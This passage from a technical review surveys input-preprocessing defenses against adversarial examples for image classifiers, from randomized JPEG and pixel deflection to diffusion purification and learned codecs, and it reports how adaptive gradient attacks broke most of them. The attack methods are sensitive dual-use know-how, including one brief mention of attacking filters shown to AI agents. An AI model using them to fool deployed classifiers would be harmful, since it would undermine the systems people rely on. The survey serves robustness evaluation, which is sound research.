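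The defender could remove more frequencies and retrain the network on what is left. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with only the lowest 45 × 45 of their 224 × 224 frequencies, about 4% of the total. Its accuracy was 70.8%, against 76.2% for an ordinary network, so it did not need most fine detail. But this filter keeps waves of up to 22 cycles across the image. The perturbations that Guo, Frank and Weinberger confined to the lowest eighth have at most about 14 cycles, so they would pass through almost unchanged. Those perturbations were computed for a different network and might not succeed as often on the retrained one, but an attacker could repeat the search on it.

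To also block the perturbations with only 588 adjustable values, the filter would have to remove waves of up to about seven cycles. Those waves make up the broad shapes, shading and areas of colour that people see first in a photograph. Networks need them too, though how much depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, then tested them on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

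A network can still learn from the fine detail that remains. Yin and colleagues reached over 50% accuracy on ImageNet with images whose remaining content was nearly invisible to people. But a defense that kept only that detail would rely on the frequencies where small perturbations are strongest relative to the image.

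## 2018 to 2022: more randomness, learned denoisers and guarantees

A fixed filter strong enough to remove every perturbation also removes much of what the classifier needs. From 2018, defenders therefore tried to make their filters harder to predict, or trained a network to do the filtering. Attacks on the filter and classifier together broke most of these defenses. One random defense adds heavy noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It has been proven robust, but only to small perturbations.

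### Random JPEG compression

JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and a filter can vary the quality from block to block. *Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) picked each block's quality at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. An image of 299 × 299 pixels has about 1,400 blocks, so the filter has roughly 4^1,400 possible outcomes, compared with 12,528 for random resizing and padding.

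Low JPEG quality settings also damage clean images. The team therefore retrained four copies of a ResNet-50, each on images compressed at a different quality, and had them vote on the label. They called the retraining "vaccination" and the whole defense SHIELD. The table compares SHIELD's accuracy on ImageNet with that of the original network when its inputs are compressed with ordinary JPEG.

| Defense | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 |
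|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

Das and colleagues reported stopping as many as 98% of attacks in the gray-box setting and 94% in the black-box one. Both percentages match their DeepFool results, where ordinary JPEG achieved the 98% and SHIELD the 94%. Even JPEG at quality 100, which barely changes an image, undid nearly all the damage from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, so those two attacks were a weak test. SHIELD beat every individual JPEG setting against FGSM and its iterative form, but none of the attacks was designed to account for the filter.

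A year later, *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks that accounted for SHIELD's compression. Five of SHIELD's eight inventors were on the team. They used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG but didn't imitate the random blocks. Their attack compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities, ran every version through all four networks, and averaged the logits from these 16 combinations. With 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 levels out of 255, it reduced accuracy to 1.7%. In 64.3% of cases it forced the label that the system had ranked least likely. The 16 combinations were enough to defeat a filter with 4^1,400 possible outcomes, presumably because a perturbation that survives each quality on the whole image also survives a patchwork of them.

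Keeping the networks' weights secret helped more than the random blocks did. An attacker who knew the defense but had to train substitute networks still lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 21.4%, though the attack never produced the target label.

Cornelius also found a fault in SHIELD's original evaluation. The published code cropped every image to its centre, a step meant only for training, so images that fooled one implementation of the defense didn't fool the published code. The original attacks hadn't accounted for the crop, which contributed significantly to the reported robustness. Luo and colleagues had shown in 2015 that cropping undoes static attacks.

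### Swapped pixels and a trained denoiser

In 2018 CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, accepted two more filters. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, relied on the fact that classifiers tolerate a little natural noise. Their filter works in three steps:

1. It estimates where the main object is from the activity in the network's last convolutional layer. It combines the maps for the five most likely classes, in case the top one is wrong.
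2. It picks pixels at random, mostly from the background, and overwrites each with another pixel from a small window around it. The main setting changes 100 pixels, about 0.1% of the image.
3. It rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets and shrinks their coefficients towards zero, which removes the weakest ones.

The test used ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. With a vote over ten random runs, the filter raised accuracy from 20.0% to 81.5% under FGSM and from 4.8% to 98.0% under Carlini-Wagner, and 98.9% of clean images kept their correct label. Swapping one pixel in a thousand, without the wavelet step, was enough to reach 79.7% under FGSM, so this too was a weak test. Prakash and colleagues left out PGD because they believed it did not scale to large images.

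The other filter, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had won the NIPS 2017 contest. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. They first trained it to match the clean image's pixels as closely as possible. At a perturbation budget of 16 levels, this removed more than 60% of the average pixel difference, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small remaining difference grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and at the top layer it was almost as large as for the unfiltered adversarial image.

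They therefore changed what the denoiser learns to minimize:

‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here D is the denoiser, x′ the adversarial image, x the clean one, and f_l the output of a late layer of the classifier. The denoiser now had to reproduce the classifier's late-layer output for the clean image instead of the image's pixels. When f_l was the logits, accuracy at 16 levels rose to 69.2%, and clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%.

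The denoiser's output differed from the clean image more than the adversarial image did. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser partly removes the perturbation and partly adds one of its own that makes the image easier to classify.

#### Both defenses fall to zero

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke both filters with existing methods. The trained denoiser is a neural network with ordinary gradients, so they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. With a budget of only 4 levels, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could force any chosen label. For pixel deflection, they used BPDA to get past the swapping step. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and 97% of images received the chosen label in nine out of ten random runs.

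The disagreement was partly about which attacker matters. Liao and colleagues called their attacks white-box, but conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" was the right word because the attacker didn't know about the denoiser. They thought black-box attacks were the more likely threat in practice, and their denoiser had done well against those in the contest. Athalye and Carlini replied that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in place. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker solely to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent.

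*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that an attacker can make a learned filter produce images with more harmful noise than the adversarial examples it receives. It proposes training the filter on attacks against the full system. This removes part of filters' appeal, because the defender must again run attacks during training.

### A barrage of transformations

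SHIELD and pixel deflection each randomized one kind of change. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many. Its filter, BaRT, has 25 transformations, including reduced colour precision, added noise, JPEG compression and a whirlpool-like distortion. BaRT chooses up to ten of them, gives each a random strength, and applies them in random order. The team could defeat each transformation individually, but hoped that no single perturbation would work against most of the combinations.

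The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives n!/(n − k)! as the number of ordered sequences of k transformations chosen from n. If any ten of the 25 transformations can be combined, there are about 12 trillion sequences, not counting the random strengths. EOT doesn't have to cover them all, but its gradients must be similar enough for their average to be useful.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a post about the work, gives these accuracies on ImageNet:

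| Network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

The post describes BaRT as 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defenses. BaRT's accuracy was 36%, and the ratio is large mainly because the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 1.5%.

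Unlike most earlier defenders, the team seriously tried to break its own filter. It trained a small network to imitate each transformation for BPDA and averaged over 40 random draws at each step of the attack. The experiments took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines. In its post, the team draws an analogy with cryptography to argue that an attack may require too much computation to be worth trying.

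The team also measured the absolute cosine similarity between the gradients of successive attack steps. It averaged 0.28 without transformations and 0.016 with ten, which the team took as evidence that no single perturbation could work against so many transformations. But two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions would average only about 0.002, so the gradients probably still contained a weak signal that a better attack could use.

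#### Two related filters in 2020

Two of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 randomize the input, as BaRT does, though they did not test BaRT itself. One of the two, ME-Net, resembles total-variation minimization in that it drops pixels at random and rebuilds the image, in this case by a matrix method. Its inventors had attacked it with BPDA but did not average over the random draws, and they measured 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced this to 15%. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone achieves.

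Mixup Inference blends the input with randomly chosen other images and averages the results. Its inventors had tested it by running several attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, but averaging failed attacks doesn't produce a strong one, and accuracy stayed at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over the random blends within each attack step, which can give a useful direction even when the individual gradients are noisy. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network without the defense.

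#### The retest of BaRT

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested BaRT in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt it with help from BaRT's inventors and ran it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All attacks used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16 levels, and differed only in how they computed gradients.

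| Gradients | Nearly complete BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| BPDA with trained stand-ins | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| BPDA with the identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained stand-ins, which the BaRT team had used, worked worse than treating the filter as if it did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so it can't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. The stand-ins were also trained on untransformed images, but during an attack they receive images that earlier transformations have already altered. And in a chain of transformations, one bad gradient can make the rest inaccurate. Räber and colleagues later found a trained stand-in very effective against JPEG, which changes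 an image only within small blocks.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random filter they could, to rule out poor settings as the reason for any failure. They chose from 33 transformations, replaced non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and tuned the strengths and probabilities automatically. The standard EOT attack lowered accuracy with the filter on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%, while their own attack lowered it to 6.3%.

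The improvement came from less noisy gradients and better use of them. Under idealized assumptions, the error of a random-gradient search after T steps is on the order of 1/T + s/√T, where s measures how much the gradients vary between draws. Standard EOT averages the losses from each draw. The new attack averages the logits first, then maximizes the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, which reduces s. It also gives less weight to gradients that pass through some of the network's layers, and it uses momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the other changes without momentum lowered it only to 51%.

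The random filter made the attacker work harder, since the attack's progress took more than a thousand steps to level off, but it didn't remove the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a tuned random filter kept 29.9% accuracy at a budget of 8 levels, and 41.3% after adversarial training with the new attack. Two adversarially trained networks without a filter kept 45.3% and 46.9%.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which appeared a few months after this retest, still describes BaRT as one of the few defenses that hold up against tailored attacks. It used the original implementation, including the non-differentiable transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues ran their strongest attack only on differentiable filters, and their best result against nearly complete BaRT reduced its accuracy to 25.2%, so the evidence against the full version is weaker.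 But accuracy had halved when the attacker just used better gradients, so 25.2% is probably an overestimate of its robustness too.

### Filters designed to resist BPDA and EOT

In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) built two filters from image operations that leave the picture recognizable but violate the assumptions behind the attacks. BPDA with the identity assumes that the filter's output is close to its input, and EOT assumes that a manageable number of random draws gives a usable average gradient. The team reported that even the strongest attacks they tried succeeded less than 7% of the time after dozens of hours on graphics processors.

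A filter that violates BPDA's assumption can still be easy to attack if the attacker can differentiate it directly. In the BaRT retest, attacks using exact gradients were far more effective than those using trained approximations of the filters. A filter that resists a ready-made BPDA attack may therefore do so only because the attack approximated it poorly.

Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Sitawarin and colleagues tested Qiu's filters. The 7% is the inventors' own figure and is best read as a result against particular attacks. Researchers were also slow to learn of retests. *FenceBox* (2020), a platform for comparing 15 such filters under attacks including BPDA, describes pixel deflection's resistance to advanced attacks as unexplored, although Athalye and Carlini had reduced its accuracy to 0% two years earlier.

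### Why training for the randomness weakens it

In 2022 Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, challenged the common belief that randomness makes adversarial examples harder to find. They found that most random filters vary too little to stop even ordinary PGD without EOT. Each PGD step uses a new random draw, so the errors partly cancel over many steps.

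Their other finding is about training. A random filter damages clean images, so defenders usually train the classifier on filtered images until it tolerates the damage. Suppose that it learns to tolerate the filter perfectly. Then for every random draw t and every image x,

f(t(x)) = f(x)

This also holds for an adversarial image x + δ, so f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ). If δ fools the classifier without the filter, it fools the defended system on every draw, so the attacker can ignore the filter.

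The two-pixel classifier from the example of static and adaptive attacks, which labels an image "light" when 3a − b exceeds 1, also illustrates this. Suppose the filter now swaps the two pixels half the time. The static attack changes them from 0.52 each to 0.49 and 0.55. The label is wrong in that order, but a swap raises the score to 1.16 and corrects the label, so the filter defeats the attack half the time.

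Training on swapped images might produce a classifier that treats both pixels alike and labels an image "light" when a + b exceeds 1. Swapping would then have no effect on its output for clean or adversarial images. An attacker who lowers both pixels of a light image to 0.49 brings the sum to 0.98, so the classifier mislabels the image on every draw.

Gao and colleagues found that random filters protect less as the classifier becomes more invariant to them. Real classifiers become only partly invariant, so the protection weakens gradually. Skipping the training that builds this invariance doesn't avoid the problem, because a classifier that the filter confuses will also mislabel clean images.

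Training on randomly altered images can still make the classifier more robust. In the two-pixel example, an attacker has to change each pixel by 0.02 to reach the new classifier's boundary, compared with 0.01 for the old one without a filter. ME-Net's training seems to have had a similar effect. When Tramèr and colleagues removed its filter and attacked only the network, they couldn't get accuracy below 10%. The complete defense kept only 13–15%, so most of the remaining robustness came from the network.

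### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a defense that uses randomness without relying on it to confuse the attacker. The defense adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every intensity in the image, classifies the result, and repeats this many times with new noise. It then outputs the most frequent label.

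Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives the most common label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the second most common one. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation can change the majority label if its L2 norm is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

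#### Why the guarantee holds

The noise turns one image into a cloud of possible noisy images. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud by δ without changing its shape. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The classifier gives a noisy image the same label whichever cloud it came from, so the share of votes for each class can't change much.

The proof bounds how much a perturbation δ can change the vote shares. In the worst case, the images that receive label A fill one side of a flat boundary, and the perturbation points straight at that boundary. A's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the runner-up's rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers A's share from 90% to no less than 75% and raises the runner-up's to no more than 25%. At size 0.64, both bounds reach 50% and the guarantee ends. The Neyman–Pearson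 lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that no other arrangement of labels is worse.

Such an argument does not work for random resizing and padding. The defense can turn a clean image into any of 12,528 images, and its adversarial version into any of another 12,528. The two sets generally have no image in common, so nothing limits how differently the classifier may label them.

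#### Noise, votes and training

An ordinary classifier would make many mistakes on images with noise of σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of about 128 levels out of 255, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Tolerating the noise helps here, because it raises p_A and so increases the radius. The guarantee doesn't require the noise to break up the perturbation, so Gao and colleagues' argument doesn't undermine it.

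The defender can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it from votes. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error and assumes that all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up. Ten unanimous votes then show only that p_A is at least 0.501, which gives a radius of almost zero. A hundred unanimous votes show that it is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes per image, enough for a radius of up to about 1.9. Earlier defenders had also averaged over random draws, but without such a bound, their votes offered no protection against a perturbation that fools most draws.

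The proof covers every attack within the radius, including future ones, so EOT and better gradients can't overturn it. But the radius is small for large images. If an attacker changes all 150,528 intensities of a 224×224 image equally, an L2 norm of 0.64 allows each to change by only 0.4 levels, about a twentieth of the common budget of 8 levels. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, the same norm allows about 3 levels.

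On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of test images with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, a measure called certified accuracy. The method needs a classifier trained to handle the noise. From 2022, researchers avoided this requirement by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary network classified the image.

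## 2022 to 2026: diffusion models and learned compression as filters

Unlike a blur or a JPEG encoder, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN tried to model what photographs look like, but the image generators of 2017 were weak. By 2022 generators were far better, and researchers tried the approach again. Some used diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures, and others used learned codecs, which compress and rebuild images with neural networks.

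### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to estimate the noise in a noisy photograph. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this process into a filter called DiffPure, which starts from the attacked image instead:

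1. **Add noise.** The filter computes √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, where x is the image and n is standard Gaussian noise. The number α starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the "diffusion time" t runs from 0 to 1. The filter stops at a chosen time t*.
2. **Remove it.** The diffusion model works back from t* to 0. At each step it subtracts some of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

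On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for their main test. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255, five times the common perturbation budget of 8. The noise hides the perturbation along with the fine texture, and the model generates new texture over the shapes that remain. Part of the perturbation survives if t* is too small, but the model may generate a realistic image of something else if t* is too large.

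Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as the noise grows, but the proof doesn't establish how much noise is enough. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 intensities of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels. At t* = 0.1, the noisy versions of the clean and adversarial images form two distributions whose centres are about ten standard deviations apart, so they hardly overlap. Randomized smoothing relies on such overlap for its guarantee, whereas DiffPure has to rely on how its denoiser and classifier happen to treat the two distributions.

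In its first tests, DiffPure kept more accuracy under attack than comparable adversarially trained networks. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 512 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, while the best adversarially trained network of the same design kept 65.24% without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%.

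DiffPure also defended against types of attack that were not used in adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ perturbations had 49.0% accuracy under L∞ attack, but only 4.8% under an attack that slightly warps the image. With DiffPure, accuracy was 70.0% under the L∞ attack and 55.0% under the warping attack.

Nie and colleagues also tested a version that removes noise without drawing fresh noise at each step. It did slightly better on clean images, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%. They credited the randomness with the difference. It could equally mean that their attack couldn't handle the randomness, in which case their test overstated the robustness of the random version.

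### Why the gradients are hard to compute

Every denoising step in DiffPure is a neural network with ordinary derivatives, so in principle an attacker can compute gradients through the filter itself, without a stand-in. Long chains of steps make this difficult. With 100 steps, the filter's gradient is a product of 100 matrices of derivatives, and backpropagation normally keeps the network's internal results from every step in memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB.

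Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process that follows a differential equation. It finds the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, reconstructing the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, so the reconstructed images differ slightly from the real ones and the attacker evaluates the derivatives at slightly wrong points.

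Gradient checkpointing is simpler. The attacker stores only the image and the random noise at each step, which take little space, then recomputes the network's internal results one step at a time while working backward. This gives the exact gradient for that random draw. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that this roughly doubles the running time. The technique dates from 2016, so it was available when DiffPure appeared.

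Besides memory, *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients and the large randomness of the process as obstacles. Because of the randomness, the attacker also needs EOT, with 20 draws per step in most of these tests, and each draw requires another pass through the whole chain.

### How far the first figures fell

Lee and Kim approximated the gradient by removing the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the chain fitted into memory. They still ran the full defense when they measured accuracy. Three years later, Du and colleagues used exact gradients. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

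| Evaluation | Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | Stand-in | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shortened chain | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Shortened chain | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with EOT | Exact | 41.76% |

Better gradients explain most of the drop. When Lee and Kim ran PGD with the adjoint method, DiffPure still kept 74.38% accuracy. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, was also a poor choice for this defense. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) repeats that warning but uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training results.

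On ImageNet, Du and colleagues cut DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from the original 40.93% to 22%. They used only 100 images, so the true figure could be about eight points higher or lower. They also attacked an older purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 had been 54.90% under BPDA, but a slightly smoothed version was only 6.08% accurate against an attack using exact gradients.

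Other diffusion filters did worse than DiffPure. GDMP steers the denoising to keep the output similar to the input, which helps preserve the image's content. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. That rose to 38.44% without the steering and fell to 6.88% with a different similarity measure. The input contains the perturbation, so an output closer to the input presumably keeps more of the perturbation.

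Lee and Kim then proposed their own filter, which purifies the image eight times and uses less noise in the early rounds. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10, well below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet it was slightly ahead, with 42.15% against 39.11%. Räber and colleagues later objected that Lee and Kim had tested this filter only with the attack that broke its predecessor, not with one designed for it.

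Nie and colleagues had found that purification and adversarial training worked better together than separately. Lee and Kim found the reverse under the stronger attack, where adding purification lowered one adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and more noise lowered it further.

#### One attempt or many

DiffPure may label the same adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how testers score repeated runs. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single run understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the image again. If the system errs on 20% of runs, an attacker with ten tries gets at least one error 89% of the time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that diffusion purification "collapses" once testers account for repeated tries.

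A defender can respond by purifying each image many times and averaging the predictions, which takes proportionally more computation. Du and colleagues tested this defense with 50 purifications per image, so their 41.76% figure already includes the benefit of averaging.

Evaluations can also overstate an attack's strength. Du and colleagues object to counting an image as broken as soon as one random purification run leads to a misclassification. *DiffAttack* had reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and rechecked its images with 50 purifications each, they measured 61.57%.

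*How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) removes the randomness by fixing the model's random draws. The improvement in robustness on CIFAR-10 is then about 24%, compared with nearly 70% in earlier reports. This test is harsher than the usual white-box setting, which lets the defender keep the draws secret. Still, the drop suggests that a large part of the reported benefit came from the draws and a smaller part from moving images back towards natural ones.

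Papers continue to report high accuracy for new purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% on CIFAR-10 for a purifier with fixed random draws, against a 20-step BPDA attack that is given those draws. But in tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA, more than twice its accuracy under attacks with exact gradients. The PurSAMERE result is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone attacks the purifier with its exact gradients.

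### The same denoiser with a guarantee

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model for randomized smoothing, whose robustness guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the attacks used to test it. They denoised images with a ready-made diffusion model and passed them to a ready-made classifier, instead of training a classifier on noisy images. The smoothing proof applies to any function that assigns a label to a noisy image, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together.

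The procedure differs from DiffPure in how it sets the noise level, removes the noise and labels the image. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and finds the diffusion time at which the model expects that much noise. Diffusion models usually scale intensities from −1 to 1, so this time must satisfy (1 − α)/α = (2σ)². For σ = 0.5, this gives α = 0.5. The model then removes all the noise in a single step, and the classifier labels the result. The defender repeats this with new noise and takes a vote. One step gives a blurrier image than many steps would, but it saves computation when a vote can require 100,000 repetitions per image.

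Without retraining, the method certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% in 2019 for the same small radius.

Voting wouldn't give DiffPure a comparable guarantee against the perturbations usually used to test it, which change each intensity by up to 8 levels. DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17, for which 100,000 unanimous votes would certify an L2 radius of about 0.65. Changing every intensity by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.7, well outside that radius.

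### Compression with neural networks

JPEG applies a fixed cosine transform and rounds the coefficients. In a learned codec, an encoder network turns the image into a small grid of numbers, the codec rounds and stores them, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture. Designers train both networks to minimize

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the number of bits stored, and distortion measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. Realism measures how closely the rebuilt images, taken together, resemble natural photographs. The designer sets λ and β. A codec trained only for low distortion tends to blur what it can't store. With a high β, the decoder generates plausible detail instead. For example, the codec might discard the exact leaves of a tree and replace them with others.

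*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* compares two learned codecs with JPEG at quality 25. HiFiC is designed for realism, and ELIC mainly for low distortion. The test images came from Imagenette, and the classifiers were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows accuracy under ten-step iterative FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack computes its gradients through the codec.

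| Filter | ResNet-50, static | ResNet-50, adaptive | ViT, static | ViT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

Against a static attack, the learned codecs protected the ViT much better than JPEG did. They also discarded far more information, storing about 0.15 bits per pixel compared with JPEG's 0.78, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning. Against the adaptive attack, no filter kept accuracy above 28%, even on ten easy classes. The abstract's description of the remaining protection as "substantial" is too strong.

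Compressing an image several times in a row seemed to help a great deal. After five rounds, JPEG at quality 25 kept more than 90% accuracy even when the attacker passed gradients through every round. *Keep It Real*, by the same four researchers, overturned this result a few months later, in August 2025. On ImageNet, accuracy with a 50-round JPEG filter was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when the attacker computed them through one round. The extra rounds had made the gradients less useful to the attacker but had not removed the adversarial examples.

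### Does realism make a codec harder to attack?

*Keep It Real* is the most careful test of compression filters so far, and its result is partly positive. Räber and colleagues placed six codecs in front of ImageNet classifiers. JPEG, ELIC and Hyperprior are designed for low distortion. HiFiC resembles Hyperprior but is also trained for realism. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable realism setting, β, which the team could change within a single network.

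They used these attacks, all with an L∞ budget:

- **Static PGD** on the classifier alone.
- **PGD with the codec's own gradients**, or a differentiable version in the case of JPEG.
- **BPDA with the identity** as the stand-in.
- **BPDA with a trained stand-in** for the codec.
- **An attack on the codec itself**, which tries to make the rebuilt image differ as much as possible from the input.
- **An adaptive realism attack**, which takes gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting.

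The attack on the codec did little damage. The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy under the other attacks at a budget of 4/255, mostly with ten steps.

| Codec | Clean | Static | Own gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
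| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 51.04% | 26.68% | – | – |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 59.28% | 39.00% | – | – |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

JPEG, a useful baseline, lost fewer than five points of accuracy to the static attack and nearly all its accuracy to the adaptive ones. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found the same pattern on 60 pages shown to AI agents, where an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of agents protected by a JPEG filter from 40.0% to 8.3%.

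Hyperprior failed completely once the attacker replaced its useless gradients. The high-realism versions of MRIC and CRDR were the most robust. The adaptive realism attack lowered CRDR only a little further, to 34.50%.

#### The case for realism

Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes these codecs hard to attack. In both MRIC and CRDR, robust accuracy rose steadily as they increased realism. It peaked at an intermediate level of distortion, because too little keeps the perturbation and too much destroys the object. They propose that invented detail covers up the perturbation and that realistic output stays close to the classifier's training photographs.

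They also give several reasons to think the effect isn't gradient masking (obfuscated gradients). CRDR's own gradients worked better than either BPDA stand-in at this budget, the opposite of what happened with Hyperprior. With 400 attack steps and a budget of 16/255, accuracy with high-realism CRDR fell to 1.30%, so the gradients do lead to adversarial examples. The loss surface around an image was also about equally rough at low realism (a standard deviation of 0.334) and high realism (0.316), so realism doesn't seem to add masking.

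#### How well the case holds up

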